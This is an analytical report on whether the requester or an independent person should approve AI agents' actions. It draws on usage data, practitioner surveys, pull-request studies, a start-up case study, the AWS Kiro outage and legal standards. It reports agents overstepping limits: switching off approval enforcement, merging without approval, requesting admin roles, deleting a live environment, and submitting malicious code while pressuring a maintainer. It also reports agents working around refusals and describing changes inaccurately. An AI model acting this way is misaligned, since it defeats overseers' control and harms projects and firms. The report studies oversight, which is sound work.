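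By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover programs such as Python, which can do almost anything, so in practice the rules allow almost every command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. A firm that relies on requesters to approve an agent's actions can therefore end up with no approver, even though no one in the firm decided that it should.

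### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm that agents did in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, and the account holders had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10 (deleting rows from a production database scored 7), and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

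In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took an action of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under auto mode. The share was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Nobody assigned these users to a mode at random. People may keep manual approval because they work on systems where mistakes do serious damage, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The two groups also seem to differ in other ways. Among business customers, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic attributes this to fewer interruptions, but busier developers may also be more likely to choose auto mode.

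The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Anthropic doesn't publish the counts, but suppose the systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then have occurred in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions, eliminating auto mode's advantage. Users also didn't necessarily read every command in manual sessions, since many have written broad rules.

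The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is safer than a requester, but better evidence that requester approval fails to prevent some serious harm. In some of these sessions, requesters must have either approved a damaging action they never asked for or allowed it in advance.

An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode's classifier blocked the action. A requester who didn't know what the role allowed might well have approved it, because they had asked for access to be set up.

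### How practitioners say they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the detailed questions on permissions. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read none of the agent's code and shipped it once it passed a test.

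Among practitioners, 76.6% look more closely when an agent wants to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Two thirds are less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task. The person who gave the task has an advantage over an outsider here, since noticing that a request doesn't fit depends on knowing the task well.

Interviewees also described failures that this advantage didn't prevent. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change only one project, but it changed others too. Another approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected. The same person once refused several requests in a row, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. They couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with their refusals.

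Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. An independent approver would need this even more than a requester does, because a manager who refuses one payment may never see the agent's next attempt, especially if the amount is too small to need approval.

The paper also warns software makers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may approve out of fatigue or haste. Its figures probably understate both fatigue and haste, because the participants were volunteers describing their own habits. Among them, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the broad rules and skipped checks in Anthropic's records, although the two groups of users may differ.

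### Who merges an agent's code

Pull requests leave a public record, so researchers can study far more of them than permission prompts. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced 29,585 pull requests from five coding tools, most of them from mid-2025. Automated accounts merged only 54. A person had reviewed 33 of these first, so the software may just have carried out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review.

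An independent approver may not have checked the rest, because Chung and Hassan count whoever merged a pull request as its approver, and that may well have been the requester. About three quarters of the pull requests from OpenAI's tools went from development to merge without a recorded review, while about 90% of Copilot's entered a review stage. Projects' rules may explain part of this difference.

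Chung and Hassan treat the 21 unreviewed merges as the maximum number that agents could have decided on their own. But they identify automated accounts by type and name, so they count an agent that merges code through a developer's account as a person. If agents in the sample did this, the true number could be higher.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software run faster. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code normally open pull requests through the user's account. That user also merged 81% of the merged pull requests from Codex, 95% from Cursor and 84% from Claude Code. Copilot, Devin and Jules have their own accounts, so someone else has to merge their pull requests, but that person can still be the one who requested the work.

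Requesters who merge their own agent's work often do it quickly. Of 306 such merges, 209 came within an hour of the pull request opening, and 97% of those had no written comment from a person. In one, the owner of an audio project merged a 19-line change from Codex after four minutes. The change was supposed to store data so that the program wouldn't recompute it each time a user zoomed in, but the code never stored it.

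This example fits the pattern in experiments where people worked with a coding agent, because the change did roughly what the owner had asked for and looked finished. A colleague might also have missed the problem.

### Whose approval matters most

Qi and colleagues also compared pull requests by agents and by people in five projects during the first half of 2025. Nearly all the agents' pull requests came from Devin, which has its own account.

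| | Agents' pull requests (1,059) | People's pull requests (953) |
|---|---|---|
| Another account reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Another account approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged | 41% | 80% |
| Merged, when another account had approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, when no other account had approved | 12% | 61% |

Pull requests that another account had approved were as likely to be merged when Devin wrote them as when a person did. The gap in merge rates came from pull requests without that approval, because people merged many of their own, while Devin usually needed someone to merge its work. These projects therefore applied separation of duties more strictly to Devin than to their own developers.

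Some of that strictness may have had little to do with the code. In one of the projects, Devin proposed deleting two lines that it said duplicated some text. The pull request got an automated comment but no approval, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it soon afterwards.

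An approval from "another account" may still come from the person who requested the work. A third project received a Devin pull request that named its requester. A maintainer who appears to be that person suggested an improvement and merged the code after a second maintainer had approved it, so in effect this was dual approval. Without the second maintainer, the requester's approval would have looked just as independent in the figures.

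Approval also doesn't guarantee that code works as described. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged changes, chosen partly because they were practical to test. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered less, and nine made no significant difference or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the software's behaviour in a way the description didn't mention. The researchers didn't compare changes merged by requesters with changes approved by someone else, so these results can't show which kind of approver does better.

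### Reviews by people and by agents

Much of the recorded review of agents' code comes from other agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had at least one from a person. The 61% figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed, even though someone may have approved them without commenting.

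In projects where both agents and people opened pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests gave instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Someone who gives an agent instructions is acting more like a requester than an approver, even if the comment appears under "review".

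Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, came closest to separating the two roles. Of the agents' pull requests in the sample, 40.1% were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The developer clearly should not count as one when the question is who should approve an agent's action.

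Agarwal and colleagues also found that human review of agents' pull requests has become more common. In mid-2025, over half of the merged pull requests from agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for people's code. The older studies may therefore overstate how much agent-written code is now merged without human review. The trend doesn't show whether the added reviewers were the people who requested the work or their colleagues.

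None of these records can show how carefully anyone reviewed the work. Chung and Hassan point out that a 30-second glance and a thorough review leave the same entry. Outsiders usually can't see a project's approval rules, so they can't tell whether a missing review broke one. The log records the account that carried out a merge, which may not belong to whoever decided to merge.

### Seventy-one approvals at Bashi AI

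The difference between a recorded approval and the actual decision is easiest to see from inside a firm. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) compares GitHub's records with transcripts of agents' work at Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes credit-analysis software. Manji was the technical lead of its three-person engineering team. The firm was preparing for an outside audit and wanted its records to show that every change had been approved by someone other than its author.

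Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account. When one of the two engineers opened a pull request, a session reviewed it, checked that the automated tests had passed and submitted an approval from Manji's account. GitHub recorded the approval exactly as if Manji had given it personally.

Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team and its agents merged 263 pull requests into the main code, not counting routine updates by a bot. All of them complied with the firm's rule. In each case, an account other than the author's had approved the exact version that was merged, and that version had passed the required test.

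| Account that opened the pull request | Account that approved it | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| Manji's, usually through an agent | An engineer's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| An engineer's | Only Manji's, through an agent | 71 |

The 71 cases in the last row make up 27% of the total. In 57 of them, the engineer's pull request also carried signs of an agent's work. In these cases, one agent had helped write the change and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub showed two people.

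Manji made some of these 71 decisions and had a session pass them on, but left the others to the sessions. The engineer's change therefore had a human approver other than its author in some cases, and only a separate AI model as approver in the rest. Manji kept no record of who made each decision, so nobody can now sort the 71 into the two groups.

GitHub's requester rule wouldn't have helped, because it applies when Copilot opens a pull request under its own name. Here, the accounts that opened and approved the pull request both belonged to people.

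The other 192 approvals may not all have been entirely human work either. One engineer described using agents to read the code, run the tests and draft reviews, then checking the agents' findings and deciding what to post each time. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so Manji couldn't tell whether an agent ever submitted an approval for them.

### When agents can change the rules

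Manji's account could also change the settings that enforced the approval rule, so the agents using it could too. On 25 September, shortly before the team began working under the rule, a session switched off enforcement for administrators. That session and its helper agents merged nine pull requests without approval before restoring enforcement about two hours later. Four days later, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting after ten seconds. Most later exceptions fell under a recorded emergency procedure, and enforcement stayed on from 3 October.

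Written instructions without enforcement did not reliably restrain agents. In August, an agent told to research and report, and to do nothing else, merged two pull requests. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents. Software fully enforced only three of them, and 35 existed only as text.

Even with a real approval, an agent can merge code that differs from what the person approved. On 14 October an agent merged seven linked pull requests in 58 seconds, after an engineer had approved all of them. Each merge changed the next pull request, so six of the approvals no longer matched what the agent was merging, and tests on the new versions hadn't started. The agent broke no rule, because the approval rule didn't cover the working copies of the code it was merging into. When the combined change was ready for the main code, GitHub cancelled the old approval and the engineer had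 to give a new one.

Payments need the same protection. If a manager approves a payment of 48,000 euros and the agent then changes the account number, the approval should lapse.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting approvals only from a list of named people, and letting only people change the settings. Any record of who made a decision should also come through a channel that the agent can't use. Three days after the study period ended, the agents were still using Manji's account.

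### What made review useful

Manji asked the two engineers when their reviews had made a difference. Both said it was when they had tested a change against something outside it. One found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own machine, although it had passed the automatic checks, and the team fixed it before merging. The other mentioned trying boundary values, the extreme inputs where code often breaks.

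Reviews added little when the engineers only confirmed what the automatic tests had already shown, or reapproved unchanged code after a routine update. One engineer said that reading a change on its own, "like a model would", hadn't helped much. This fits the theory and the experiments on the value of separate evidence.

One engineer also approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a separate problem first. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it recorded two ordinary ones, and Manji's account merged both without the fix. An approver who has a condition should withhold approval until someone meets it.

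These are the views of two people whose manager was asking the questions. The study covers one small firm, and Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and used AI to help write it up. The study also didn't measure whether the 71 changes contained more faults than the others. The case is good evidence that a firm can satisfy a two-person rule without a second person, but it can't show how much damage this does.

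### An outage at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an outage at AWS the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro deal with a problem in a live system, and it chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Particle News, which summarises other outlets' reporting, adds that employees said Kiro had the same permissions as a human engineer and that its changes went through without a second person's approval.

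Amazon disputes the cause. In a rebuttal described by GeekWire, it acknowledged a limited disruption to one service in one region but blamed user error. An engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also says no customers enquired about the interruption and calls the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

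Both explanations can be true. Excessive permissions can explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, and the lack of a second approval can explain why nobody else had a chance to object. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Under that default, the person who gave Kiro the task also approves its actions. But a senior employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention", so it is unclear whether anyone saw an approval prompt before the deletion.

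Whatever the cause, Amazon's remedy included "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't specified who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access for an agent. The wording also doesn't specify whether the peer reviews each action or only the access. If it's only the access, a colleague could approve an engineer's work on a live system without seeing the command that deletes part of it.

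A colleague might not have stopped Kiro either. Rebuilding a broken environment can be a sensible repair, and the colleague would have needed to know what depended on that environment. The public accounts don't include enough detail to judge how obvious the danger was.

The following month, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported, citing the Financial Times, that a stricter rule would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every change made with AI help. An internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" partly to such changes.

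Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* reports that an Amazon spokesperson also disputed the report of a new review process and described the meeting where engineers discussed the outages as part of normal business. The article also cites CNBC's finding that someone had removed the point about generative AI from the meeting document beforehand. It is therefore unclear whether Amazon ever adopted the rule.

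The reported rule makes some sense, because a senior engineer is more likely to recognise a dangerous change and to feel free to refuse it. But it would send every AI-assisted change, however trivial, to a small group of people who have other work to do. They could soon approve changes as routinely as the users who click through permission prompts. The rule would also leave senior engineers' own agents without the extra check.

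### A malicious contribution

Nobody in the Amazon case suggests that the agent or the engineers meant any harm. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The project had no part in the test, and the agent also pressured its maintainer. A human reviewer from outside the test stopped the contribution, and the institute says that no harm resulted.

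The institute had turned off the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so the incident isn't evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. One success also isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers would catch such code. But the reviewer was in a good position to refuse, because they hadn't given the agent a task and didn't need the code. An approver on the requesting side would have had less reason to look closely, because any damage would have been to someone else's project.

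## What laws and control standards require, and who answers for an approved action

Bashi AI adopted its two-person rule to prepare for an audit, and Amazon announced mandatory peer review after an outage. Laws seldom require a second person's approval. The EU's AI Act requires it only for certain biometric identifications, and SLSA, a voluntary standard for software security, requires it only at its highest level. The US government's catalogue of security controls and the criteria for SOC 2 audits mostly leave the choice to the organisation. Singapore's non-binding framework for AI agents recommends human approval before payments. None of the five requires an ordinary firm to have a second person approve the clerk's 48,000-euro payment.

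### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, according to the European Commission's online copy of the current text, *Article 14*. The system's design must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

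Knowing about typical errors may not do much to prevent them. In Skitka's flight simulation, explaining these errors to students beforehand reduced only some of them. The article also doesn't prohibit the requester from being the overseer.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under the Act's explanatory recitals, one of them can be the person operating the system, so the rule allows a form of dual approval. "Separately" suggests that each person should form their own view, but the article doesn't expressly require a blind check.

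This rule has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, wherever EU or national law treats a second verification as disproportionate. Police and border agencies will probably be among the main users of such systems, so the rule may apply to rather few matches.

The rule does not apply yet, because an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. The Act penalises "operators", meaning mainly the businesses and public bodies that supply or use the system, so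 a fine would normally go to the firm and not to the employee who approved the action.

### Duties that the organisation chooses

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of controls for computer systems, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Control AC-5 requires an organisation to identify which duties it will divide between individuals and to set access permissions to match. The catalogue leaves the list of duties blank for the organisation to fill in, so an organisation could omit the approval of agents' actions and still comply.

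A related control, AC-3(2), requires two authorised people to approve a command before it runs, but the organisation again chooses which commands this covers. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to reduce the risk of collusion, and warns that waiting for two people can be dangerous in an emergency.

The catalogue also repeatedly refers to "processes acting on behalf of users", which bears on whether an agent counts as a person. On that reading, an agent that proposes a payment for the clerk acts on the clerk's behalf, so the clerk's approval doesn't bring in a second individual. Stripe takes the opposite view and treats an agent's access key as an independent actor.

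Federal law makes NIST's controls compulsory for most US government systems. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online reference, lists AC-5, the control on separation of duties, in the standard sets for moderate-impact and high-impact systems. Other organisations can make the control binding on themselves. Tarleton State University's *AC-5* makes it mandatory for the Texas university's high-impact systems.

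SOC 2 is an audit report on a service company's controls, which business customers often ask to see before they sign a contract. The criterion most relevant to coding agents is CC8.1, which covers changes to software and other systems. *SOC 2 Academy* (Kirkpatrick, 2019) quotes it in full. CC8.1 requires the company to authorise, test, approve and implement its changes, among other steps, but doesn't require different people to do them.

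The guidance under the criteria, known as points of focus, mentions the second person. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, revised these points in 2022, and Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes the revised version as requiring that nobody approve or test their own work. But points of focus only "may assist management" in designing controls, according to the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020). AAFCPAs (2023), an accounting firm, advises that a company can meet a criterion without covering every point of focus.

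SOC 2 is therefore voluntary unless a contract requires it, and even then a company has some freedom over who approves. But once a company describes a two-person rule as one of its controls, the auditor can test whether the company follows it. Bashi AI found that the records can pass such a test even when an agent has submitted the second approval.

### Two trusted persons

SLSA's *Source* is stricter about whose approval counts. Its highest level, Level 4, requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as a project's main code. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an approval from GitHub's AI reviewer would not count.

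The two people can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If an agent uploads code through the requester's account, the requester and one colleague appear to be enough. If the agent has its own account, no human has uploaded the code and two people have to review it, although the requester could be one of them. Both cases come close to dual approval, but in the first, the requester may count as having agreed to code they never read.

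An organisation can exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates the outside software a project depends on. A robot qualifies only if no single person can influence its identity or code. A coding agent that follows one developer's prompts seems a poor fit, but the definition doesn't mention prompts, so a firm might argue that its agent qualifies.

The two people must approve the final version, and the software must show reviewers clearly what the change will do. SLSA recommends that reviewers check at least the code's security. A project can choose not to aim for Level 4 unless a customer insists on it.

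### Singapore's advice on agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), deals most directly with agents of the five texts. It advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes actions and for irreversible ones, such as making payments, sending communications and permanently deleting data. It also recommends approval when an agent does something unusual, such as opening a database outside its normal work. For high-risk actions, the organisation can make the approver write a justification before answering.

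IMDA gives examples of how companies divide these responsibilities. At PwC Singapore, staff specify the sections of a report, agents draft them, and the end users or subject specialists approve the result, so the requester may also be the approver. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos on where clients' wealth came from, and designated reviewers make the final decision. The second arrangement suits a bank because it has to satisfy regulators as well as the employee who requested the memo.

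According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, told parliament that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. Asked about mandatory rules, the ministry committed only to watching how the framework works and adjusting it.

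### Who answers for the 48,000 euros

Suppose the firm pays the forged invoice and discovers the fraud a week later. The clerk and the manager both acted honestly, and the firm had authorised each of them to approve payments of this size.

| Who approved | Who answers to the employer | Who answers to the bank | Who answers to the supplier in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk | The clerk | The firm | The firm |
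| The manager | Mainly the manager, and the clerk for what they passed on | The firm | The firm |
| Both | Each for their own part of the check | The firm | The firm |

To parties outside the firm, it usually makes no difference whether the person who gave the agent the task or someone else approved the action. A bank treats an instruction from an authorised employee as the firm's own. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank had no duty to question a clear instruction from a customer whom fraudsters had deceived. It left open a claim that the bank should have done more to recover the money. The customer was an individual, but the reasoning seems to apply to a company whose employee makes an honest mistake.

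If the firm's agreement with the bank requires two people to authorise a payment, a bank that pays on one person's authority has gone beyond its instructions, and the firm has a much better claim against the bank. The firm doesn't gain this advantage if the two-person rule exists only in its own agent software.

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check that the payee's name matches the account number before making a transfer. If the forger's account is in another name, the bank should send a warning. When an agent submits the payment, that warning might go to the agent, so the approval prompt needs to show it to a person.

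The supplier can normally still demand its money, because paying a forger doesn't settle the debt. But courts may consider whose carelessness let the fraud succeed. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer wired about $736,000 to a hacker who had broken into the seller's email. A US appeals court sent the case back to decide whether either dealer had failed to take ordinary care, and said the loss could be split between them. In such a dispute, evidence that someone phoned the supplier would probably help the firm more than a second signature.

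The firm can't easily blame the agent either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its website chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision was on a small claim and doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal also didn't have to decide what an approval would change, because no employee had approved the chatbot's answer. From January 2026, California law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute the cause of the harm or argue that other people were at fault.

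Who approved matters much more inside the firm. If the clerk approved alone, the employer can ask the clerk why nobody called the supplier. If only the manager approved, the employer can put that question mainly to the manager, and the clerk has to explain what they told the manager and where that information came from. If both approved, each can answer for their own part of the check, provided the firm assigned the parts beforehand. Otherwise, each can reasonably say they thought the other had called the supplier.

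An employer can discipline an employee for approving a harmful action more easily than it can make them repay the loss. German courts generally excuse employees from liability for slight negligence, divide the loss for ordinary negligence, and put all or most of it on the employee only for gross negligence or intent. In *Peebles Media Group v Reilly* (2019), a Scottish employer sued a credit controller for about £108,000 after fraudsters posing as the managing director tricked the employee into making payments. The court rejected the claim, but the employee had already lost their job.

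A clerk who invented the supplier could face prosecution, and so could a manager who knowingly approved the payment. A manager the clerk had deceived would answer only for carelessness. The bank may also be liable if it ignored obvious signs that an employee was stealing. In *Singularis v Daiwa* (2019), the UK Supreme Court upheld on this ground an order for an investment bank to repay a company, even though the person who took the money ran the company.

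### What the law has not settled

Courts have decided few cases about agents that act for a firm, and three questions are particularly uncertain.

If a classifier approved a payment that no person saw, a court might well find that the firm authorised it, because the firm gave the agent access to the account and chose to let a model review its actions. But payment law mostly assumes that a customer consents to a payment in an agreed way, and a forged email that takes over the agent is a little like a thief who takes over the account.

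It is also unclear how much a human approval protects the company that supplied the agent. The supplier could argue that the clerk's approval was the real cause of the loss. The firm could reply that the agent confidently gave a false account that the supplier should have expected people to believe. The contract may settle the matter by limiting the supplier's liability. EU legislation is of little help to the firm, since the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025. New EU product liability rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property and do not cover a company's lost money.

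The third uncertainty is how carefully an approver has to check. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that, for high-risk systems in the EU, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions for use. No comparable rule exists for an ordinary payment agent. A court would probably compare the approver's conduct with normal practice in accounts departments, but normal practice for supervising agents is still developing.

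### The case for each approver

One argument for having the requester approve the agent's actions is that they know the purpose of the task, live with the result and can't blame a colleague for missing a mistake. This argument works best for a sole trader who pays from their own account, or a developer whose agent edits only their own files, because the person who approves also bears the loss. It is weaker for the clerk, because the 48,000 euros belong to the firm and the clerk can still blame the agent.

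An independent approver makes fraud harder because a dishonest clerk has to recruit or deceive someone else. NIST rightly limits the stated aim of AC-5 to reducing malicious activity "without collusion", since pairs in the bribery games often cooperated. Independent approval also helps auditors and customers, who can't easily judge hours of conversation between a clerk and an agent but can check whether a named person outside that conversation approved the payment.

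As at Bashi AI, a name in the log isn't enough proof. The firm also has to show that a person used the account and saw evidence from outside the conversation. A requester's approval can't provide the same assurance, however careful the requester was, because outsiders can't rule out a harmful request.

### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. This objection applies to both approvers. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with confusing information.

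A later case shows that a human supervisor can deserve blame without being the only one at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had done too little to prevent such complacency.

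A defender of approval steps could reply that the clerk has far more control than the Air France pilots did, because the clerk can refuse, has time to make a phone call, and loses nothing by waiting a day. Removing the approver would also remove a chance to catch the forgery. This is a good answer when the approver knows enough to use the veto. But adding a manager who gets 200 requests a day and sees only the agent's summary gives the firm another person to blame and hardly improves its chance of stopping the payment.

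*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty systems seem acceptable without fixing them. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would be able to review both before the agency goes ahead.

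Green was writing about government decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where nobody can look up the right answer. Checking an account number is easier, and some displays have helped people reject far more of an agent's unsafe actions. So Green's criticism doesn't show that human approval is useless for agents. But a firm that cites its approval step as a reason to give an agent access to its bank account should be able to show how many bad payments the step stops, and most firms probably don't know.

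### When an approver can fairly answer

Both objections are much weaker if the firm gives approvers what they need to make a real decision. The legal texts already contain most of the requirements, though no single text combines them for AI agents.

Approvers need information that could show them the action is wrong. Under Article 14, overseers should be able to interpret a system's output, and SLSA requires a clear view of what a change will do. To check the invoice, the manager needs the account number on file and some way to reach the supplier. It would be unfair to blame a manager for missing a forgery that nothing on the screen could have revealed.

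Approvers also need time to check each action. If calling the supplier takes six minutes and the firm allows one minute per approval, the firm has in effect ruled out the call. IMDA recommends monitoring how quickly approvers respond and how often they override the agent. A manager who approves every payment within three seconds may be careless, but if every manager does it, the workload is more likely the cause.

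The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A firm could sensibly apply the same test to agents that the Act doesn't cover. A new accounts assistant may not know that a change of bank details is a common sign of fraud. If the firm never explained this, it shares responsibility for the assistant's approval.

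Authority has to include a practical power to refuse. An approver lacks it if the requester is their boss, if refusing counts against their performance, or if the agent can send the same payment to another approver. The firm can test this by looking at what happened after past refusals. If managers who held up payments got complaints and no thanks, they have little practical power to refuse.

The firm needs a record of who decided and on what basis. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department, and that logs distinguish between an agent acting independently and one acting for a particular user. For each approval, the firm should also record what the approver saw, which checks they made and whether any software answered for them. This protects the approver as well as the firm. A manager who can show that the prompt hid the bank's warning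 about the name has a defence, and so does a clerk who can show that the manager had agreed to phone the supplier.

When one of these conditions is missing, the person who could have supplied it should share the blame. If the finance director set the one-minute limit, the director should have to explain why nobody had time to call.
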